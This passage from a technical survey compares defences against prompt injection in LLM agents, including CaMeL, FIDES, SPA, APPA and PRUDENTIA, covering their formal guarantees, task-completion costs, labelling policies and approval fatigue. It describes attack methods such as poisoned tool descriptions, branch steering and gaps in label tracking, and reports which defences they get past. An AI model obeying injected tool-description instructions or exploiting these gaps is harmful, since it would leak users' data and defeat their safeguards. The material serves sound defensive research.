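Here Δ is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. If every run finishes, Δ is zero and the observer learns nothing. If 10% of runs fail to finish with one secret and 20% with the other, Δ is at most 0.15. The observer may still learn something from whether a run finishes.

A second theorem shows that the planner can endorse any untrusted input, meaning mark it as trusted, without making secrets leak, even if an attacker chose all of that input. Endorsing it can still make the agent do the wrong thing, as in the two runs where the agent paid the forged bill.

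To avoid CaMeL's problem with repeated attempts, Randori's planner tests and repairs its program on artificial data before the program runs on the user's real account. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified Randori's theorems, which apply to the same interpreter that runs the agent. But the theorems don't protect against a wrong label on a data source or a check that the developer left out of a tool. They also treat tools and data sources as parts of the program, while a real agent uses outside services.

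### Poisoned tool descriptions

An attacker who writes a tool's description can reach the planner directly, because the planner has to read tool descriptions before it can plan. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) explains that the planner can mistake an instruction in a description for a necessary step in the user's task. The attacker's step then becomes part of the trusted plan, and control-flow integrity ensures that the agent carries it out.

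Models are much more likely to obey an instruction in a tool's description than the same instruction in a tool's output. In tests of ten models, *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) reports these rates:

| Kind of model | Obeyed the description | Obeyed the output |
|---|---|---|
| Built for use as agents | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| General | 46.0% | 16.7% |

Nine of the ten models showed this pattern. The models seem to treat a tool's output as data but its description as instructions, so a model that scores well against instructions injected into emails may still be easy to attack through its tool descriptions.

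A malicious tool can succeed without any instructions in its description. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) covers tools that web pages offer to visiting agents. Malicious tools with instructions in their descriptions succeeded in 59% of tests on average. A malicious tool with only a plausible business name still succeeded in 39%, and a filter that looks for instructions would find none in it.

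Other injection defences miss some poisoned tool descriptions because they look for malicious instructions elsewhere. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) tests one that removes such instructions from tool outputs, which leaves the attacker's text in the description untouched. MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's request, easily catches descriptions that give forceful orders because the agent obeys them in both runs.

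COBRA asks the user to approve each tool description and stores a fingerprint of it. If the tool's maker later changes the description, the fingerprint no longer matches and COBRA asks again. This doesn't help a user who approves a description that is already malicious, but COBRA also checks each call against the branch's limits. That check stopped all 1,210 MCPTox attacks that changed which tool the agent called or what it sent. In the other 13, the agent made the same call it would have made to a harmless tool, and the server secretly did something harmful. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same limitation in a different system and recommends signed descriptions, sandboxes and monitoring of what tools do.

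### Gaps in policies

Even a system that tracks every label correctly depends on its policies. A survey of attacks and defences, *SoK* (2026), notes that CaMeL assumes correct policies, and that several permitted flows can still combine into a leak. For example, one policy might let an agent copy a salary file into a team folder, while another lets it invite a contractor to that folder. Each action may be reasonable by itself, but together they give the contractor access to the salaries. A policy can prevent this only if it accounts for who might later gain access to the folder.

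### Attacks inside and outside the guarantees

Many of these attacks succeed without breaking any guarantee, because the designers never claimed to stop them.

| Attack | Does it break a guarantee? |
|---|---|
| Forged bill | No. CaMeL's designers exclude it, and Randori's planner had endorsed the file. |
| Branch steering | No. Control-flow integrity only requires the agent to follow its plan. |
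| Tagged Branch | Not explicit secrecy, which excludes implicit flows. It does violate relative security. |
| CaMeL's missed labels | They defeat CaMeL's label tracking, but its designers had not proved that the tracking was complete. |
| Boundary laundering between CaMeL agents | Yes. It breaks control-flow integrity for the whole system. |
| Poisoned tool descriptions | Usually not, because most designs assume that descriptions are trustworthy. |

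Attackers have tested separated designs less hard than filters. People in Nasr and colleagues' competition found 178 successful attacks against Prompt Sandwiching alone, but no comparable public competition has targeted CaMeL or FIDES. The tests of FIDES and SPA used versions of AgentDojo's stock attack, which wasn't designed to corrupt values or influence which branch an agent takes. Foerster and colleagues, however, optimised their pixel attack against the vision model, and it got past every cross-check they tried.

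Adaptive attackers have tested at least one simple check outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked the model's responses before users saw them. This supports putting checks outside the model, but checking text for secrets is much simpler than tracking data through an agent's tools and branches.

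Low attack success rates can also be misleading. In tests of CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7, *MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of the protection came from runs that were secure but didn't complete the user's task. Of 5,581 such runs, 4,706 made at most two tool calls. Small samples are another problem. Two of the models running Randori resisted every attack in the 47 harder banking pairs, but Garby and colleagues calculate that the true resistance rate could still be as low as 92.4%.

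Proofs can cover attacks that nobody has tried. Within their assumptions, Dongol's fence theorem and the LLMbda theorems hold however the attacker words the injected text, so sending more injections would be a poor way to test them. A serious attacker would look for a wrong label, a missing policy or a software bug. Garby and colleagues, for example, found CaMeL's missed labels by studying its interpreter.

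## How many tasks separated agents still complete

Policies that stop attacks also stop some legitimate work. Researchers measure this loss by giving an agent the same user tasks with and without a defence and comparing completion rates. Published losses range from about 2 percentage points to more than 40, depending mainly on how often the agent has to read untrusted text before it can decide what to do.

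### FIDES with GPT-4o

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks without attacks and averaged the results of five runs. They used GPT-4o, so the exact figures are out of date, but they show how the method leaves some tasks unfinished.

| Environment | No defence | Basic agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
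| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

With checks on, FIDES beats the basic agent in every environment except Travel, because hiding untrusted results in variables keeps its context trusted.

The researchers' headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the basic agent. That is a difference of about 8 percentage points (50.0% against 41.9%) when both agents have policy checks. Compared with an agent that has no defence, which completes 84.3%, FIDES completes 34 points fewer. A developer who has already decided to enforce policies can use the 8-point figure to choose between the two agents, but one who is still deciding whether to enforce them needs the 34-point figure.

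These averages weight each environment equally, although Workspace has 40 tasks and Banking has 16. If every task counts equally, the three rates are about 82%, 41% and 52%, and the loss is 30 points.

The paper also reports a much smaller drop in task completion, 6.3%, from hiding data in variables. That figure is for o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, with the policy checks turned off. GPT-4o lost 23.7 points in the same comparison. Neither figure measures the drop for a secure agent, because without the checks, attackers could still succeed against FIDES.

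The gap is smaller under attack. Injections diverted the undefended agent from its tasks, and its average completion rate fell to 72.0%, while FIDES with checks stayed at 50.2%.

Filters can reduce task completion as much as separation does. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a detector that adaptive attackers had already beaten, with the newer model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks but reduced task completion from 89.5% to 54.4%. An attack that adapted to it still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

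### Three kinds of task

To explain the losses, Costa and colleagues separated AgentDojo's data-dependent tasks from its data-independent ones, whose steps are fixed, then divided the data-independent tasks in two. Some, such as sending three emails to a colleague on Slack, don't require any model to read the data. Others need a query, meaning that a quarantined model has to read some of the data, for instance to summarise the emails before the agent sends them.

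| Environment | Data-independent | Data-independent with a query | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

Under the policies in this test, FIDES could in principle complete every data-independent task, with or without a query. Those tasks make up 95% of Workspace and 90% of Travel, but only about 56% of Banking and 57% of Slack.

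Data-dependent tasks often fail because the planner has to read untrusted data and then isn't allowed to act. For example, one user asks the agent to check the ratings of a Paris hotel and book a room if the hotel scores above 4. The planner can have a quarantined model compare the rating with 4, but it must read the answer to decide whether to book. Reading it makes the planner's context untrusted, and the policy allows hotel bookings only from a trusted context. Many Banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which causes the same problem. Costa and colleagues regard these failures as the policies working as intended.

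GPT-4o also failed at many tasks that the policies allowed. It confused the names of variables, called tools it didn't need and used the quarantined model inconsistently. These errors explain why the basic agent did much better than FIDES in Travel. Most travel tasks use tools that the policies allow even in an untrusted context, so the basic agent could still call them after reading the data. FIDES had to work with variables, which GPT-4o handled badly.

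With o1, FIDES used its variables much better:

| Environment | o1, no defence | o1, FIDES with checks | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Travel | 82.0% | 68.0% | 14.0 |
| Banking | 96.2% | 56.2% | 40.0 |
| Slack | 87.6% | 54.3% | 33.3 |
| Average | 84.0% | 60.8% | 23.2 |

The average loss fell from 34 points to 23, and most of the remaining loss was in Banking and Slack, where data-dependent tasks are common. In those two environments, FIDES came close to the largest share of tasks the policies allow, so a better model would gain little there under the same policies. The basic agent with checks rose only from 41.9% to 44.4% with o1, because a better model doesn't make the agent's context more trusted.

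Agents completed some tasks by luck. Costa and colleagues also tested an agent that can never look at untrusted results. It should not be able to complete any of the Travel tasks, but with GPT-4o it completed 43% of them. It sometimes recommended the right hotel without having seen any ratings. In Banking, it found the price of a New Year's gift by picking the only transaction dated 1 January. With o1, the same agent completed 2% of the Travel tasks.

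FIDES also completed a task by guessing. A user asked it to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The amounts and dates were trusted, but the descriptions were hidden in variables. The planner decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. Because the planner had seen nothing untrusted, the policy allowed the change, and the benchmark counted the task as complete.

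### Stricter checks and fixed plans

SPA's checks are stricter than most of the policies in the FIDES test because they also cover the values passed to each tool. When Girrens and Wang turned on the checks with GPT-5.4-nano, task completion on AgentDojo fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. On their version of the benchmark, which splits each task into several requests, it fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

They consider this tension inherent in strict checks, because many ordinary jobs require an agent to act on outside information. They suggest setting a separate trust requirement for each argument, which FIDES already supports.

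Hiding stored data from the planner reduced task completion much less. When Girrens and Wang let the planner read the values saved from earlier requests, with the checks off, completion rose only from 62.5% to 65.9%.

Protecting the planner from poisoned tool descriptions reduced task completion far more. SPA has an optional mode that hides the descriptions of installed tools from the planner. A model makes up tools that the request seems to need, the planner writes a plan with them, and the system looks for installed tools that match. About three-quarters of runs failed because the system found no match. In this mode, completion on AgentDojo was 14.1% without the checks and 6.7% with them.

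CaMeL also commits to a program before any tool runs. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo with Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. The rate was 70% in Workspace, 45% in Travel, 38% in Banking and 29% in Slack, so CaMeL too did worst in the two environments with the most data-dependent tasks. In 22 tasks, the security rules allowed the program but it didn't do what the user wanted, whether or not CaMeLoT had checked it first. The researchers expect a stronger planner to reduce those failures. They didn't run Haiku without a defence, so the test doesn't show how many of the failures CaMeL caused.

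*AgentSys* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed only 30% of AgentDojo tasks. The variation between tests may come partly from whether researchers told CaMeL's planner the format of each tool's results. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave this out, and a test that didn't add it would understate CaMeL's usefulness. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider adding it a small job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

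### Plans for screens the planner never sees

Agents that operate a computer through its screen seem especially unsuited to planning in advance, because they normally look at the screen before every click in case a window has moved or a notice has appeared. In CaMeL-NOVA, the version of CaMeL that Foerster and colleagues built for such agents, the planner has to write the whole plan without seeing the screen, so it anticipates what might appear and writes a branch for each possibility. Before each action, quarantined models check one of the plan's predictions about the screen, such as "the login page is open". If the prediction is wrong, a fallback branch can try another way to reach the same goal.

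Many routines are the same whatever the user wants, such as closing a cookie notice, checking whether a browser is already open or recovering from a failed click. The researchers put these in the planner's standing instructions, so the planner only has to work out the steps specific to the task.

CaMeL-NOVA's plans for AgentDojo averaged 41.1 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with 4.9 tool calls and 52 lines for CaMeL's. About half of each CaMeL-NOVA plan consisted of fallbacks that didn't run, but the extra branches helped. On 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, the agent completed 35 within three attempts. With a general prompt and no verification step, it completed 11.

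Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. The result comes from 109 OSWorld tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31 (28.4%) |
| 2 | 46 (42.2%) |
| 3 | 57 (52.3%) |
| 4 | 61 (56.0%) |
| 5 | 62 (56.9%) |

The 57% counts a task as complete if any of five independent plans worked. With one attempt, the agent completed 28% of the tasks. A user could get the 57% result only if something reliably picked the right plan before the agent ran it. Running all five in turn wouldn't work as a substitute on a real computer, because a failed attempt may already have sent a message or changed a file.

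The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. The 109 tasks appear to be those that Claude had completed without the defence. It was credited with 139 of the benchmark's 369 tasks (37.7%), but 30 of those count as successes by default because OSWorld can't score them automatically, which leaves 109. The undefended agent therefore gets 100% by construction, which makes CaMeL-NOVA look worse, though the undefended agent would probably fail some of the same tasks on a second run. On the other hand, the researchers stopped the undefended agent after 15 steps to save time and money. Its published score with 50 steps is 58.1%.

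Extra attempts also explain the surprising claim that CaMeL-NOVA improves small models' performance by up to 19%. UI-TARS, a small open model, scored 24.4% alone and 29.0% with CaMeL-NOVA, but the higher score is based on up to three attempts per task. On the 339 tasks that OSWorld scores automatically, UI-TARS completed about 60 alone, while CaMeL-NOVA completed 51 on its first attempt.

These tests measure only the drop in completed tasks caused by planning in advance, because Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies. The agent was still vulnerable to branch steering.

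### APPA with models from 2026

APPA does risky reading in disposable branches and looks for a permitted way to continue when it blocks an action. Kravchenko and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash on the 24 tasks of AgentThreatBench, an existing set of attacks on agents, and on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office jobs. They ran five versions of the agent, with different defences or none, under an ordinary prompt and under one that encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in data. They repeated each test five times, for a total of 6,600 runs, including 1,320 with APPA's full protection.

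In those 1,320 runs, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model, prompt and benchmark. The next table averages the results over models and prompts. For Bench-Corp, the unprotected agent is APPA with permissive policies.

| Benchmark | Completed without protection | Completed with APPA | Attacks that succeeded without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | 90% | 71% | 33% |
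| Bench-Corp | 91% | 89% | 33% |

The 19-point loss on AgentThreatBench probably overstates how much separation reduces task completion. More than half of APPA's failures on the memory-poisoning tasks came from three tasks in which the agent found the right answer but didn't use the exact phrase the scorer required. In another task, the instructions were only to look up a customer, but the agent also had to resolve the customer's ticket to pass.

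The loss of 2 points on Bench-Corp probably understates the loss a company would see. Kravchenko and colleagues designed the benchmark to exercise APPA's features and wrote policies to suit its 20 jobs. A company would have to write policies for jobs that weren't designed around APPA.

On Bench-Corp with GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of runs. It completed 56.5% without disposable branches and 35% without the search for a permitted way to continue. No attacks succeeded in either case. Blocking unsafe actions was enough for security in these tests, but the agent completed far fewer tasks without help continuing after a block.

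Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo, partly because its stock attacks no longer work on new models. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the injections in 160 undefended Workspace runs. They also point out that AgentDojo tasks usually end once the agent has read something and acted on it, so the benchmark doesn't record whether a restrictive label would have blocked the agent's next task. The AgentDojo results for FIDES, CaMeL and SPA may therefore understate how many tasks an agent would be unable to complete in a long working session.

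### No successful attacks in 1,320 runs

Zero successes don't prove that the success rate is zero. Suppose each run gives an attacker the same chance p of success, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no successes in 1,320 runs is (1 − p)¹³²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper bound:

(1 − p)¹³²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0023

With 95% confidence, the success rate would then be below about 0.23%. At a rate of 0.23%, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails could still expect about two successes.

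The runs weren't independent, though, because they repeated 44 task designs 30 times each, with different models and prompts. If all 30 runs of a design would succeed or fail together, the test has only 44 independent observations, and the upper bound rises to about 6.6%. The real uncertainty lies between that case and full independence.

Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Many Bench-Corp jobs have no attacker and test whether the agent breaks a rule by itself, for example by sending a release code twice. Nobody rewrote the injections after seeing how APPA responded. The researchers also supplied the policies and tool descriptions, so the runs don't show how often these would be wrong in a deployed system.

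### Tokens, time and money

Separated agents usually make more calls to language models, which takes time and money. The measurements of this overhead for CaMeL on AgentDojo come from the designers of rival defences. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes the added time to CaMeL's repeated attempts to generate a working program. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL increased the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash from about 12,000 tokens per task to 127,000.

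| Source | Model | Time per task, no defence | Time per task, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ToolFence* | Qwen3-max | 6.3 seconds | 81.7 seconds |
| *AttriGuard* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.5 seconds | 165.5 seconds |
| *AttriGuard* | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.2 seconds | 105.4 seconds |

A delay of a minute or two may not matter for a background job, but it would make an assistant frustrating to talk to.

The relative increase in token use was much smaller for agents that use a screen. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. One likely reason is that an ordinary screen-using agent already uses many tokens by calling its model before every action, while CaMeL-NOVA's planner writes its plan once. The five attempts behind the 57% result would multiply token use again.

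Foerster and colleagues also built a version based on FIDES, which calls the planner at every step with the full history. Its completion rates were similar, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Costa and colleagues acknowledge they didn't design FIDES for efficiency. For example, it sends the quarantined model one question at a time when it could send several at once.

*SPIDES* (2026), which applies information flow control to browser agents, shows a smaller cost increase than the older system. With models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, a task cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for an undefended agent.

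### Whether better models narrow the gap

Better models can complete tasks that an agent would otherwise fail through poor planning. Switching from GPT-4o to o1 reduced FIDES's average loss by about a third. In CaMeL-NOVA, the planner mattered much more than the model that read the screen. Three very different screen-reading models all completed between 65% and 68% of the same 60 tasks within five attempts. When Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed the most, with 12. Weaker planners left out fallbacks for unexpected screens.

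A newer model isn't always better at working within a defence. Kravchenko and colleagues ran Microsoft's FIDES software on AgentThreatBench, with data hiding enabled and the ordinary prompt. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 66% of runs but GPT-5.6 Luna only 27%, although the two models did about equally well without a defence.

Showing the planner the policies, as PRUDENTIA does, can also prevent needless violations, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026).

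Even the best planner can't complete some other tasks, because the information it needs is in text it isn't supposed to read. Even in SPIDES's tests with recent models, the agent asked to look at hidden values between one and three times per task on average. If the policy then forbids the action that the task requires, someone has to change the policy or vouch for the text.

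## Who sets the labels, writes the policies and approves exceptions

Someone has to label an agent's data, write its policies and decide what happens when a policy blocks something the user wants. In most tests of separated agents, the researchers set the labels and wrote the policies themselves, for a fixed set of tools. They usually left out decisions about blocked actions or approved every such action automatically. A company that deploys such an agent has to do all three jobs, and keep doing them as its tools change.

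### Where labels come from

Some labels for who may read data are easy to find. An email's sender and recipients may read it, and a shared document already has a list of people who may open it. Deciding which data to trust takes more judgement. Costa and colleagues suggest trusting an email's sender address if the mail server has authenticated it with DMARC, a standard for detecting forged addresses. An agent could also trust timestamps that outsiders can't alter. A trusted address or timestamp doesn't help much in deciding whether to trust the email's text, since a colleague's genuine message may quote a stranger's.

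Developers can use a wrapper, which is code that runs around a tool and labels its results before the agent receives them. One wrapper can serve many tools. Costa and colleagues' wrappers labelled each field of a result separately, but gave everything inside a nested record the same label.

In the test of FIDES on AgentDojo, only the fields that the benchmark's attacks use were marked as untrusted. No attacks succeeded, which is good evidence that FIDES enforces labels when they are correct, but no evidence about how often a developer would label fields correctly.

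This choice could have raised or lowered the task completion rate. Fields that no attack used stayed trusted, even if an outsider could write to them in a real system, so the planner may have read more than it should have. But an attack in one email body made every email body untrusted, including those from colleagues.

GitHub's MCP server can label data by where it is stored. According to Microsoft, which worked with GitHub on this feature, files and issues from public repositories count as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories count as private and trusted. This needs no work from the user, but outsiders' text can end up in a private repository. In Willison's example, a support email automatically became a ticket. If the company kept its tickets in a private repository, the email's text would be labeled trusted. GitHub says its Agentic Workflows similarly treat everything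 in a private repository as approved and apply no filter there unless someone configures one.

Somebody will probably notice if a field is wrongly marked as untrusted, because that blocks legitimate work, but a field wrongly marked as trusted lets an attack through without warning. The default for unlabelled data therefore matters, and Microsoft has asked developers whether its Agent Framework should treat such data as untrusted instead of trusted.

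Agentic Workflows give maintainers several ways to correct a label. Maintainers can list contractors whose content should count as approved, or mark a single issue as unsuitable for agents, which overrides any approval. A security team can keep one list of blocked accounts that applies to every workflow in the organisation. The system also logs each item it removes, with the author and the reason. A maintainer can use the log to find useful reports that the filter blocked, but not malicious ones that it let through.

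### Policies for every tool

Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels and policies to existing MCP servers. For each tool on a new server, the developer has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that passes labels from its arguments to its results, and write a policy or choose a built-in one. Someone who connects five servers with 20 tools each would need up to 300 descriptions, functions and policies. Some policies also need current information. The policy for Teams messages has to look up who is in the channel each time.

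Tallam and Miller warn that in a company with hundreds of interfaces, separate policies for each tool will become inconsistent and nobody will have an overview. They suggest shared rules, such as "share only within domain", and three levels of control:

- Read-only actions on open data need only a basic check of where the data came from.
- Changes within the user's own environment need a quick confirmation if any argument is untrusted.
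- Irreversible or externally visible actions need full checks and multi-factor approval.

They don't test this scheme on an agent. The first level would also have to exclude web requests, because an agent can leak data in a page's address even when it only reads the page.

When users add tools themselves, there may be nobody to write the policies. Microsoft suggests setting defaults from the annotations that MCP tools can carry. A read-only tool that doesn't contact the outside world could always run. A read-only tool that does contact it could run only with public arguments, and a destructive tool would need the user's approval. Results from outside sources would be labelled untrusted, and results from tools that require a login would be labelled private. These defaults, like Codex's approval requests for destructive actions, work only if the tool's maker has described the tool honestly.

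A company can instead review each tool before an agent may use it. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar proposes that the agent open a pull request describing the new tool and the access it needs. Automated tests would check the request, and a person would decide whether to merge it. He advises companies without a review process to prevent agents from installing any tools. Such a process could work for a company with security staff, but private users would have to review their own tools.

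A single badly configured workflow can expose private data. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma Labs got an agentic workflow to leak a private repository by posting one issue in a public repository. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to a misconfigured workflow. A rule against posting private data in public could have blocked the leak despite the misconfiguration. GitHub's Agentic Workflows already track which data is private, but GitHub Next says that they don't yet use this information to block leaks between repositories. Extending the system to another data source, such as Jira, requires a new component to label its data.

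### Confirmation fatigue

When a policy blocks an action, most of these designs can refer the decision to a person, and Meta's Rule of Two also relies on supervision for agents with all three properties. But people who see many approval requests stop reading them carefully, which security researchers call confirmation fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

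| | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Anthropic's classifier, on the same commands | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also makes the classifier that did well in the comparison. But those facts don't easily explain why testers blocked fewer commands as the number of requests grew.

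Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox as a safe alternative that needs configuring for each new capability.

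Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They probably reject some plans for their quality rather than their safety, but the difference still suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

Anthropic responded by removing most of the requests. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have used the classifier by default. The agent resumes asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. This saves users a lot of work, but their protection again depends on a model's judgement. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Even after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of a set of attacks designed to defeat it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes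 to production systems themselves.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

Even a careful user can approve something too broad. Dongol shows this with two versions of an agent that answers Alice's email. In each turn, the agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it. The agent also holds private data that it has no reason to send.

In the first version, Tool Approval, Alice's approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains. An attacker's email contains an instruction to send the private data. If the model follows it after Alice has approved her reply but before the agent sends that reply, the monitor allows the injected message and the attacker gets the data. The injected message also uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks Alice's reply.

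In the second version, Call Approval, Alice approves the exact text and recipient. The attacker receives only the reply she approved, but its timing can reveal whether it matches the private data. If the data is a random six-digit code, each approved reply tests at most one of a million possible codes, whereas Tool Approval can reveal the whole code at once.

Dongol's proof treats the approved reply as trustworthy. In practice, a model that has read the attacker's email may write the draft, and Alice may miss private data hidden in it. Approving every exact message also means more requests, which makes people less careful. A "don't ask again" setting means fewer requests, but it is even broader than Tool Approval because it still applies after the next call.

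McKerchar recommends using a passkey to tie each approval to one request, so that an agent can't forge or reuse the approval. This would stop the attack on Tool Approval, but it wouldn't make Alice read the message more carefully.

### Counting approvals

If people check approval requests badly, a secure agent should make as few as possible. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (February 2026), Aashish Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft measured how many requests agents make. They argue that earlier studies compared secure and undefended agents unfairly. Those studies let the undefended agent take any action, but didn't let anyone approve actions that the secure agent's policies had blocked. Since real products often ask for approval before consequential actions, the undefended agent was in effect getting unlimited approvals.

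The researchers propose two measures, which count human-in-the-loop (HITL) interventions. Let v be the number of approvals an agent needs during a task, and n the number of tasks:

HITL load = the sum of v over all completed tasks

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v ≤ k) / n

TCR@0 is the task completion rate with no approvals, and TCR@∞ is the rate with as many approvals as the agent needs. The FIDES result of 50.0% with GPT-4o was a TCR@0, while the 84.3% for the undefended agent was a TCR@∞.

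HITL load counts only completed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing more often. It has to be read together with the completion rate.

### Endorsing data once

To reduce the number of approvals, Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, the planner based on FIDES that has access to the labels and policies. Before reading hidden data, it must give a reason for doing so and list the tool calls expected to follow.

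The planner can also prompt the user to endorse the data. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the planner reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. Endorsing the email first replaces those ten approvals with one.

When no consequential action will follow, the planner can read the data without asking the user to endorse it. In one test task, the user wanted a list of appointments and a password reset link. PRUDENTIA read the calendar descriptions and the email without endorsement because it only had to show the user an answer.

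Endorsement saves time, but endorsing the wrong content can do more damage than approving one bad call. PRUDENTIA's policies let an agent send private data to new people if the agent's context is trusted. If the to-do email also contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statement, endorsing the email removes the check that would have stopped the agent. The user has to notice the instruction before endorsing the email, but an attacker can hide it in white text.

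The researchers left out the equivalent option for private data, which would let a user permanently mark a document as releasable. Whether sharing is appropriate usually depends on the recipient and the situation, so the user has to approve each release separately.

### PRUDENTIA's results

The researchers tested PRUDENTIA on AgentDojo with the same policies as the FIDES study and averaged five runs. The basic agent needed approval for every consequential action. The last column shows how many tasks it completed if someone always approved.

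| Model | Basic agent, no approvals | FIDES, no approvals | PRUDENTIA, no approvals | Basic agent, unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 50.3% | 42.5% | 72.2% |
| o3-mini | 24.3% | 50.1% | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 32.8% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 57.1% | 72.7% | 72.3% |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed as many tasks without any approvals as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals, so enforcing policies didn't reduce the number of tasks completed on this benchmark, even in a comparison the researchers consider unfair. Better planning instructions may explain part of this, because PRUDENTIA also completed more tasks than the basic agent when both had unlimited approvals. GPT-4o, the only non-reasoning model of the four, did worse with PRUDENTIA than with FIDES.

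The next table gives the total number of approvals that each agent needed when there was no limit, with its completion rate in brackets.

| Model | Basic agent | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 (72.2%) | 7.8 (56.3%) | 23.8 (61.4%) |
| o3-mini | 48.2 (62.5%) | 18.8 (64.3%) | 16.4 (69.8%) |
| o4-mini | 48.6 (70.1%) | 36.8 (75.7%) | 19.2 (73.2%) |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 (72.3%) | 41.3 (78.9%) | 7.3 (80.0%) |

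With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed about one approval for every 11 completed tasks, while FIDES needed about one for every two. With o3-mini, adding label checks to the basic agent reduced its approvals from 48.2 to 32.4, even though the way it planned did not change.

With o3-mini, allowing users one approval per task closed most of the gap between the basic agent and PRUDENTIA, raising the basic agent's completion rate from 24.3% to 54.4% and PRUDENTIA's from 59.1% to 66.1%. PRUDENTIA's main benefit is therefore that it interrupts people less, which also makes it more expensive to run. With GPT-4o, it cost about 4 to 6 cents per task, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES.

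Nobody approved any actions in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues ran the tasks without attacks, counted the actions that would have needed approval, and assumed that a user would approve those actions and stop every action caused by an injection. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. If ordinary users miss as many, the basic agent is much less secure than Kolluri and colleagues assumed, and PRUDENTIA's advantage is larger than the tables show. But PRUDENTIA is also insecure whenever a user endorses the wrong email.

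### Browser tasks without approvals

Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. They counted an attack as successful if it diverted the agent from the user's task, even if the attacker didn't achieve the final goal.

Across four models and both sites, attacks succeeded in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases against the basic agent and never against PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. In seven of the eight combinations of model and site, PRUDENTIA also completed more of the user's tasks than the basic agent, partly because injections did not distract it. In the eighth, the two agents did equally well.

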